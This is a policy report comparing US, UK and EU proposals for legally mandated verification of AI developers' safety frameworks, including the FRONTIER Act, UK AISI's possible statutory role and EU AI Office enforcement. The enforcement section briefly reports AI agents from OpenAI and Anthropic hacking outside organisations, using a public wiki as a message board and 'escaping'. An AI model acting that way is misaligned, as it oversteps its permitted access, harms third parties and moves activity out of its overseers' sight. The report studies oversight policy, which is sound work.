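Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation support the licensed-verifier approach. Trahan's office published praise for the FRONTIER Act from nine organisations in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, was not among them, but its absence is weak evidence of its view of the audits.

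Some in the industry complain that the audits would be intrusive, and they have a point. A very large developer would have to give a verifier access to unredacted records at any time and undergo both a yearly audit by a separate compliance auditor and extra assessments whenever the Under Secretary ordered them. Every outsider with access to model weights or attack methods could also leak them.

Limited access would defeat the purpose, however, because a verifier that saw only organisation charts and published reports could not discover that a test had too few attempts. The bill could reduce the burden by letting one licensed organisation do both checks for the largest developers, as the June draft did. That would also restore some government control over who does the compliance work.

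By September, LegiScan had recorded no action on the bill beyond its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Trahan released a summary of her revised version on 19 November but had not released the full text as of 29 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu is drafting his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, so his bill may compete with Trahan's for the new majority's support.

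## British proposals to give the AI Security Institute legal powers

The main American bills would either leave government testers dependent on developers' invitations or give much of the checking to other bodies. Britain already has a larger testing institute than the United States, and most British proposals concern its role. UK AISI could become the regulator of frontier AI or give technical advice to a separate regulator. Parliament could also leave the institute as it is and put legal duties on the companies.

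### What the government promised

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding requirements on the companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the promise in the King's Speech of 17 July. Nine days later, ministers said in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), that the legislation would put the institute "on a statutory footing" with a permanent remit. The rules would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful models, and a consultation would follow "shortly".

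The UK government repeated the commitment in January 2025, when it replied to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a growth strategy it had commissioned from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. Clifford had asked only for continued support for the institute's research. In its reply, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the government said it would consult on legislation and that it "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body". The delivery date was spring 2025.

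ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, relies on that reply in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The paper proposes turning UK AISI into an independent regulator and adds that the government has already promised "such a move from advisory to statutory body". The government did say it intended to make UK AISI a statutory body, which may count as a promise, but it did not promise to make it a regulator. A statutory body is one that Parliament has established by law, and it may have no power over companies. The reply included no licensing or enforcement role for UK AISI.

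Ministers then stopped mentioning the idea of a statutory footing. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that UK AISI would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. He also told it to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed. The letter does not mention a statutory footing.

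In *AI Security Institute*, the minister Clark (2025) replied to a July 2025 parliamentary question about whether the government planned to give UK AISI statutory powers. She did not say yes or no, but wrote that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". That approach is a poor fit for safety frameworks, which mostly concern what a developer does before anyone uses the model.

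According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, no bill had appeared by September 2026, when Andy Burnham was prime minister. Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling in October to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

Burnham came closer to endorsing verification on 30 November, when he told the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons committee chairs, that countries should agree on four guardrails. One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. Companies can decline both the request and the offer. Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign the guardrails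 as a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Making the institute a regulator

ControlAI asks for the most power. Its regulator would issue three kinds of licence:

- A training licence for any developer that plans to train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the main US bills.
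- A compute licence for data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are.
- An application licence for anyone building on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the application adds no significant capability.

A board within the regulator would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down. Some capabilities would be illegal whatever the model's size, including superintelligence and the ability to escape a test environment or develop other AI systems.

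The compute threshold looks too low. A data centre running at 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second would take 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or just over three years, to reach 10<sup>25</sup>. Many licensees would therefore be too small to train a covered model in a practical time. A developer might combine several small sites, which is a reason to watch them. But UK AISI has never licensed anyone and would start with a long queue of applicants.

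Applicants for ControlAI's proposed training licence would have to submit risk plans matching the commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Those commitments amount to having a safety framework, so ControlAI is in effect proposing an adequacy review of the framework before training starts. This review would come earlier than the compulsory testing in any of the US proposals.

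In the worked example, the regulator could refuse a licence until the developer specified ten attempts per hacking task or lowered a threshold of 12 that was too high. But the regulator would be judging plans for a model that did not yet exist, so someone would still have to check after training whether the developer had followed them. ControlAI wants oversight to continue during and after development but says little about inspecting a company's records.

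The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, made a different case for compulsory powers. In *Safety first?* (2024), it cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. When testers did get access, they could usually only send prompts to the model, not examine its training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a company has one version tested and then puts another into its products.

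It therefore proposed that UK AISI and the regulators of particular sectors, such as medicines, be able to compel companies to hand over models, training data and accompanying documents, and to block the release of models or products that seemed too unsafe. Sector regulators would be involved because a test of a general-purpose model reveals little about how safe it is in a particular setting, such as a hospital. The comparison with medicines is imperfect, though, because a drug regulator knows roughly what a drug is for, while a general-purpose model has no single use to test it against.

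The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted UK AISI to look at the "people, processes and governance decisions" behind advanced AI, and the power to demand documents would make this possible. It did not ask for a compliance check by name. By August 2025 the organisation was asking more basic questions about the planned bill, including who would decide what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

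A similar but simpler public petition from May 2025 asked for UK AISI to evaluate new models before public release, block any that posed a threat, and place teams inside other regulators. It did not mention company frameworks. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) recorded 15 signatures while the petition was open and projected a final total of 84. The government normally responds to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, so this one is evidence that the idea was circulating but not that it had much public support.

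### Keeping the institute as a technical adviser

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argues against making UK AISI a regulator. It proposes an independent technical body, established by law, with operational freedom from ministers. This body would be modelled on the National Data Guardian, who advises on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the enforcement powers. The paper's main reason is that companies and governments trust UK AISI as a technical body and would trust a regulator less, which could lead to it losing access to models.

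The paper also argues that Britain probably has little leverage. Most frontier models come from companies based elsewhere, so blocking a release in Britain alone would do little for safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought Britain could make access to its market of nearly 70 million people conditional on cooperation.

A British ban on a dangerous model would not stop Americans from using it. But if Britain required a developer to hand over its test logs as a condition of sale, officials would learn whether it had followed its framework everywhere. The condition would fail only if the company preferred to stay out of Britain, which is a real possibility if the demands are heavy. The Blair Institute also worries that if Britain demands too much, other governments will ask for the same access and company secrets will leak.

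One paper strongly opposes regulation by UK AISI but would still give the institute a large role in checking frameworks. UK AISI could carry out "safety-framework assessments" where these advanced its scientific work. It would also monitor whether developers complied with binding rules and publish the results. Ministers could then impose penalties based on its evidence, until an existing or new regulator took over.

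This separation may protect trust less than intended. A company that could be fined because of a UK AISI report would probably treat the institute's staff as regulators, even if another body issued the fine. The assessments would also be optional. Most of the routine work would go to private assessors, and the paper leaves the details of model access to later rules. Contributors to the paper included policy staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, though contributing did not imply agreement. These companies have an interest in a tester that cannot punish them, but that doesn't refute the argument.

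Parliament's committees have moved towards a separate regulator. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee still supported regulation by sector, in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. According to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*, the committee questioned whether the regulators had the capacity and wanted the next government to decide quickly whether AI needed its own legislation.

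The successor committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published a much tougher report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November 2026. The report treats the lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims as separate gaps. A law could close the first without closing the second. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

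The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could:

- make developers submit their safety claims to an outside check
- call a temporary halt to training runs or tests that carry high risk
- hold back a release, or ban it
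- take a service offline if its risks cannot be contained

Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting rules. An adequacy reviewer would no longer have to choose the standard of acceptable risk, and MPs could question the minister who chose it. A minister who wanted AI investment could still set a lax standard, but would have to defend it in public. The government usually has two months to answer a committee report, so a reply is due around mid-January 2027.

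The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026) also calls for a single independent regulator, but the committee of MPs and peers is mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. Kyle's letter had excluded bias from UK AISI's work, so a regulator built around the institute would have been an odd choice. The committee's press release does not say what would happen to UK AISI.

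The new body would set codes of practice and transparency requirements and could punish breaches. High-risk systems would need prior approval. The lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) write in *AI & Human Rights* that the body could also test systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones, but they doubt that a single regulator would understand every industry. The Conservative peer Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator in a June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026) and would rather have existing regulators apply common principles.

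Both objections are weak against a body that checks only frontier developers' frameworks, since that work is much the same whichever industry uses the model, but they are stronger against the committee's broader plan. The government's reply was due on 14 November, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

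### Leaving the institute unchanged

Parliament could also put duties on companies without giving UK AISI new powers. ControlAI's more recent campaigns come closest to this, although it once wanted the institute to be the regulator. In May 2026 it backed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Operators would have had to install the equipment needed for this and could have challenged an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government rejected the idea.

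ControlAI then drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. The bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or circumventing human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The government would also monitor and restrict the inputs needed to build them. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban, but the government said a ban was not the right approach. Private members' bills such as Sobel's rarely become law.

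Sobel had also proposed the May amendment and chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, so these initiatives show less independent agreement than their number suggests.

A ban or a shutdown power appeals to campaigners partly because ministers could use it without first building a regulator. But officials would still have to decide whether a model met the bill's definition, which would require testing the model or reviewing the developer's evidence. The capability trigger in Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act has the same problem. UK AISI would be the obvious body to do this work, but unless its mandate changed, it would still need the developer's permission.

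A narrower law could require developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks, as California does, without giving UK AISI the power to check compliance. The institute could still test models by invitation, but it could not demand the logs that would show whether a company had broken the law.

### Which proposals would check frameworks

| Proposal | UK AISI's role | Main powers | Check on company frameworks |
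|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's regulator plan | Regulator | Licensing, bans and shutdown | Adequacy of risk plans before training |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Shares powers with sector regulators | Compel access and documents, block release | Possible through documents, not requested by name |
| 2025 petition | Tests and blocks models | Evaluation before release, blocking | None |
| Tony Blair Institute | Technical adviser | Public reporting, penalties by ministers | Optional framework assessments and compliance reports |
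| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Technical adviser | New regulator can require verification and stop training or release | Verification of safety claims |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Not specified | New body can test, approve, withdraw and punish | Possible through codes of practice |
| Sobel's superintelligence bill | Not specified | Ban and monitoring of inputs | None |

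The committee's plan for a separate regulator has the strongest case of these proposals. It would keep the staff who test models apart from those who punish companies, as the Blair Institute wants, and it would provide the compulsory powers that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted. The Blair Institute's proposal mentions framework assessments more explicitly, but under it UK AISI could choose not to do any.

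The committee's bill would produce a check on whether developers follow their safety frameworks only if its definition of a "safety claim" included claims about the developer's conduct. If the definition covered only claims about models, such as a reported score of 10, the regulator could order a retest without asking for the developer's records. The bill would also need to give the verifier a right to see the logs and the internal safety committee's papers, and to speak to the people who wrote them.

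## The European Commission's AI Office as an existing mandate

The European Commission's AI Office is a working counterpart to the regulator that British MPs want. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand developers' internal documents and test their models. The Commission can also fine a developer or restrict its model's sale. The rules cover any company that offers its model in the EU, including the leading American developers.

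### The duties on the most capable models

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

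Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using it
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect it against theft and hacking

The Commission expects this work to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

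Safety frameworks come under EU supervision through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice rather than through Article 55, which does not mention them. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

### How the Code of Practice uses safety frameworks

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a company must write a framework that defines and justifies tiers of risk and describes the safeguards each tier requires. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing the framework.

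At least once a year, the company itself must also assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework, and record any departures and the reasons for them.

For each new model, the company sends the office a report with its test results and its reasons for releasing the model, normally by the release date. Independent outside evaluators must usually take part in the testing, though a company can go without them if it has searched and found none suitable.

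In the worked example, the AI Office would receive the framework, with its threshold of 12 hacking tasks, and the report, with its score of 10. Officials could question the threshold straight away. They might not learn that the developer had allowed only one attempt per task unless this was in the report or they asked for the logs.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. (A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, but it does not deal with safety frameworks.)

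Signing the Code gives a company an accepted way to show that it meets its duties under the Act. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it must take their commitments into account when setting a fine. But breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, so if a signatory ignored its own framework, the Commission would still have to show that the company had breached the Act.

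A company that hasn't signed the Code must show that it meets the same duties by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such companies compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. In practice the Code seems to be the standard for everyone. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have signed or to comply with all three chapters in another way. His firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he has seen the process first-hand, but he also has a commercial interest in companies taking it seriously.

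### The steps from a request to a recall

The Act sets out an escalating series of powers, and officials do not have to use all of them.

| Provision | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | Needed to assess compliance |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model | Documents are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| Article 93 | Request safeguards, restrict sale, withdraw or recall the model | Safeguards require an evaluation that raised serious concern |
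| Article 101 | Fine the provider | Intentional or negligent breach |

The office usually starts by requesting documents. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can ask for the records that providers must keep and "any additional information" needed to assess compliance, which should include test logs and the internal safety committee's papers. The request must give a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before making a request, the office can hold an informal "structured dialogue" with the company, which the Act also allows before the later steps.

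A scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, can also prompt action, though the Commission decides whether to act. By simple majority, the panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, which can lead to requests, evaluations and corrective measures. One third of the members, or 20 if all the seats are filled, can authorise a request for information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

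If the documents don't settle the question, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office doesn't have to request documents first if it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers demand the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also order the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what they are testing. With this access, the office could redo the worked example's hacking test properly, with the model's safeguards off.

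The AI Office can interview staff and inspect premises when it investigates AI systems under its exclusive supervision, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but Articles 91 to 93, which govern the models themselves, give it no such power. A compliance check would therefore depend on written records. An anonymous reporting channel for engineers, contractors and compliance staff, described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), partly makes up for the lack of interviews and inspections.

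Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to bring a provider into line with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of an EU representative, but the clause omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can request safeguards only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate".

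If a developer skips a test it promised in its framework and the AI Office finds the model harmless, the Commission might be able to fine the developer for breaching Article 55, but it has no clear power to order the test. During a structured dialogue, the developer could offer to run the test, and the Commission could then make that offer binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies promise to change their behaviour without a formal finding that they broke the law.

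In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding of an infringement. The regulation sets no maximum duration for these measures, whereas the FRONTIER Act limits provisional orders to 45 days. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission had no authority to add them.

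Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, and a company with turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. Lawfare gives a lower limit of 1% for refusing documents or access, but Mondaq's account and Article 101, as the EU adopted it in 2024, apply the 3% limit there too.

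Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must impose the fine within five years of the conduct, or of the end of a continuing breach. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a maximum of ten years. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler is closer to the recipients. In one set, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, external testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

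The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. A company may decline to answer a simple request under the separate rules for AI systems, but under Article 91 a model provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for.

The Commission did not name the providers that received requests. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some providers had received no request because the office was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

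On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, although OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. The AI Office could determine fairly easily whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay" by comparing dated records.

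By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) relays a Euronews report, which she had not verified, that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

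On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe, Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, a duty to report incidents cannot reveal all of them, even when a company is willing to comply.

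The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. The Commission has not announced a fine, a restriction on any model or a compulsory evaluation under Article 92.

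The record so far offers modest support for a legal mandate. If Euronews is right, the office could insist on answers when voluntary documents fell short, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI could have done. Both companies replied, though they were already talking to the office and might have done so anyway. It is not publicly known whether officials have compared either company's conduct with its safety framework, which is the check that matters most for these proposals.

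### What only a contested case can settle

The outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on an exemption for research. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's test incidents. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

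If the lawyers are right, a developer could break its framework's promises about internal testing without breaching the Act, at least until release. The Commission would largely be unable to supervise OpenAI's commitment to have safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model. It would have a stronger case if the model being tested was already on sale, because the exemption applies only before then.

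A court would also have to decide how much risk reduction Article 55 demands. The Code lets each company set its own risk tiers, so a developer could argue that it had met the standard it chose, and the Commission would have to show that the choice was unreasonable. Any fine could lead to years of litigation in the EU courts, and until there is a ruling, companies and officials will be negotiating over an uncertain standard.

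Political pressure may settle a case before the legal process does. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and proceedings against two of the largest would probably provoke him. The power to recall a model won't deter developers who believe the Commission won't use it.

### Staff and proposals for a stronger office

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in spring 2026, including more than 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. According to an earlier Transformer report, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of that year, so it has probably grown more slowly than it wanted. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford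 computer scientist, became its lead scientific adviser in 2026, filling an important gap.

Forty people is a small team to supervise every model with systemic risk, especially since the same unit must review frameworks, handle incident reports and prepare evaluations. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test advanced models itself. That would improve its threshold checks but not its compliance checks.

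*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter urging the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. This reliance on companies' declarations is the Code's main weakness, since a company that assesses its own compliance has little reason to look hard for breaches.

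Moving the testing to a separate body is another option, and the EU has partly tried it. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model, so this testing is probably closer to UK AISI's voluntary testing than to an evaluation under Article 92. A cybersecurity agency would also be a poor choice for testing biological risks or deception.

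A new testing institute could cover all of these risks and would separate testing from punishment, as the Tony Blair Institute wants in Britain. But it would compete with the AI Office for scarce specialists, and the office would still need enough of them to understand the results. The Commission could get some of the same benefit without new legislation by appointing outside experts under Article 92.

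The Commission may have difficulty finding suitable experts. The implementing regulation requires it to consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. The Code encourages developers to hire outside evaluators, so the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models are also the most likely to have worked for the companies the Commission wants them to check.

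## Legal powers a verification mandate needs

The EU's AI Office could demand documents from developers in August because the AI Act had already given it that power. US officials have twice tried to oversee frontier models under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. One attempt ended when a new president took office, and the other cut off public access to a model with very little procedure.

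### Two attempts with borrowed powers

The first attempt rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer industry towards defence needs and survey its capacity. Joe Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The order required companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report to the Commerce Department on the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring these reports quarterly. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final.

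The survey power was a weak legal basis for this scheme. Congress meant it to be used to find out whether industry could supply the armed forces. Critics doubted that it covered continuing oversight of software safety, and no court ruled on the question. The order also required companies only to report the tests they had run. In the worked example, a developer that allowed one attempt per hacking task could have truthfully reported its score of 10 and complied in full.

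In the second attempt, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, as Bullock recounts. Export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic presumably could not check every user's nationality, and in practice it had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. A vulnerability had prompted the decision, and outsiders disagreed about how serious it was. The department lifted the controls at the end of June.

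Officials could act quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review their actions. The department therefore did not have to consult the public first. A company in Anthropic's position could argue in court that officials had broken the Constitution or exceeded the statute, but it could not use the usual APA claim that their decision was poorly reasoned.

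Bullock favours a federal mandate and considers the episode a leading argument for one. The problem apparently surprised the government, so it improvised with powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. He expects more such decisions until Congress passes a framework.

Opponents can also use the episode to argue against a mandate. The department that imposed the controls would license verifiers and issue emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, and opponents can fairly ask why it should get more power. The episode also suggests that the government can already stop a model when it wants to.

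The supporters have the stronger argument, because without legislation the export-control power would stay in place, whereas the FRONTIER Act would at least limit its use against models. Verification might not have caught the vulnerability, but an independent report on how Anthropic had tested Fable would have given officials better evidence than competing claims about how serious the flaw was.

### Getting records and models

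A verification mandate needs a legal right to information that developers would rather keep private. The most direct proposal is the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would let the Energy Department itself demand code, training data and model weights.

The FRONTIER Act would give private verifiers and auditors most of the access to developers. For very large developers, the Under Secretary and the attorney general could ask for a verifier's unredacted report and its supporting material, which should include any test logs the verifier relied on. For developers in the tier below, they could get the compliance auditor's report but would have no express right to the evidence behind it. No official could demand a model for testing.

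The bill's list of duties that carry a fine for very large developers omits the duty to give officials the unredacted material. The attorney general could still ask a court to order the developer to hand it over.

A developer could object that compulsory access amounts to a search. The Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes, and officials usually need a warrant or the owner's consent to inspect them. Courts make an exception for "closely regulated" industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI development is unlikely to qualify because it has so little history of regulation.

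*Patel* also points to a solution. The Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest records on demand, because a hotel could be punished for refusing without first having a chance to take its objection to a neutral decision-maker. Written demands are easier to defend, since courts generally enforce an agency's subpoena if the agency has the authority to issue it, the request is reasonably specific and the records are relevant.

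Using private verifiers may not avoid Fourth Amendment limits, because in 1989 the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that refused a verifier could be fined up to $1 million a day, and the bill has no procedure for contesting a demand before the fines begin. Congress could let the developer take its objection to a judge within a few days and suspend the fines until the judge rules.

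This would barely weaken a compliance check, because the check depends more on old records than on surprise. It would weaken the check more if the developer could delete the logs in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act requires very large developers to keep the material behind each assessment for five years, but it sets no general duty to keep test logs.

Employees are another source of information. The June draft protected staff who reported violations of federal law, but Bullock thought this was nearly worthless because state laws already cover such reports. He wanted to protect people who disclose serious dangers even when no law has been broken, as in Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section.

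### Making rules that bind

Someone also needs the power to set the minimum content of frameworks, or the verifier will be checking commitments too vague to violate. In the United States, an agency normally does this through notice-and-comment rulemaking under the Administrative Procedure Act. It publishes a draft rule, invites public comment, responds to the significant comments and issues a final rule with its reasons. A company can then challenge the rule in court on the grounds that the agency exceeded its powers or ignored important evidence.

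The FRONTIER Act would require this process for all its regulations and allow 180 days for the main ones, which would be fast. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan writes that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment even if the rules were late, and those frameworks could then be as vague as some in California are now.

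Courts have also become less willing to let agencies fill gaps in their statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishers challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers on their boats. The statute let officials require observers but did not clearly say that these boats had to pay. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but only in words that a judge will read as granting it.

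The case is closely relevant to AI audits, which would also make companies pay for the people who monitor them. A verification law should therefore state who pays, what the regulator may require and what happens after a bad report. The June draft expressly let Commerce make rules on risk "thresholds" and "methodologies". Under that wording, the department could plausibly have told the developer in the worked example that a threshold of 12 was too high. The FRONTIER Act calls for "minimum requirements" that address how a developer identifies its thresholds. A developer could argue that these requirements cover its explanation of a threshold but not the number it chooses.

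The bill also does not explicitly connect its rules to its penalties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes frameworks as "conforming to the Sec. 3 minimum requirements". But section 4, which creates the duty to publish a framework, does not mention those requirements, and the fines apply to violations of section 4. A judge would probably read the two sections together, but one added sentence would remove the doubt.

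Companies worry that rulemaking will lock in bad tests or that officials will change the rules unpredictably. Khan adds that an agency free to revise its own standards can be swayed by whichever company knows most. She thinks notice and comment protects against both problems, because outsiders can see and contest each change, and companies can plan. OpenAI's blueprint does not include this process. Notice and comment is slow, so a rule should contain requirements that rarely need to change, such as stating the number of attempts, and leave the tests themselves to guidance or to verifiers' plans.

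### Published frameworks and free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Courts are lenient when a law requires purely factual and uncontroversial commercial statements, such as warning labels, but much stricter when it makes a company express an opinion.

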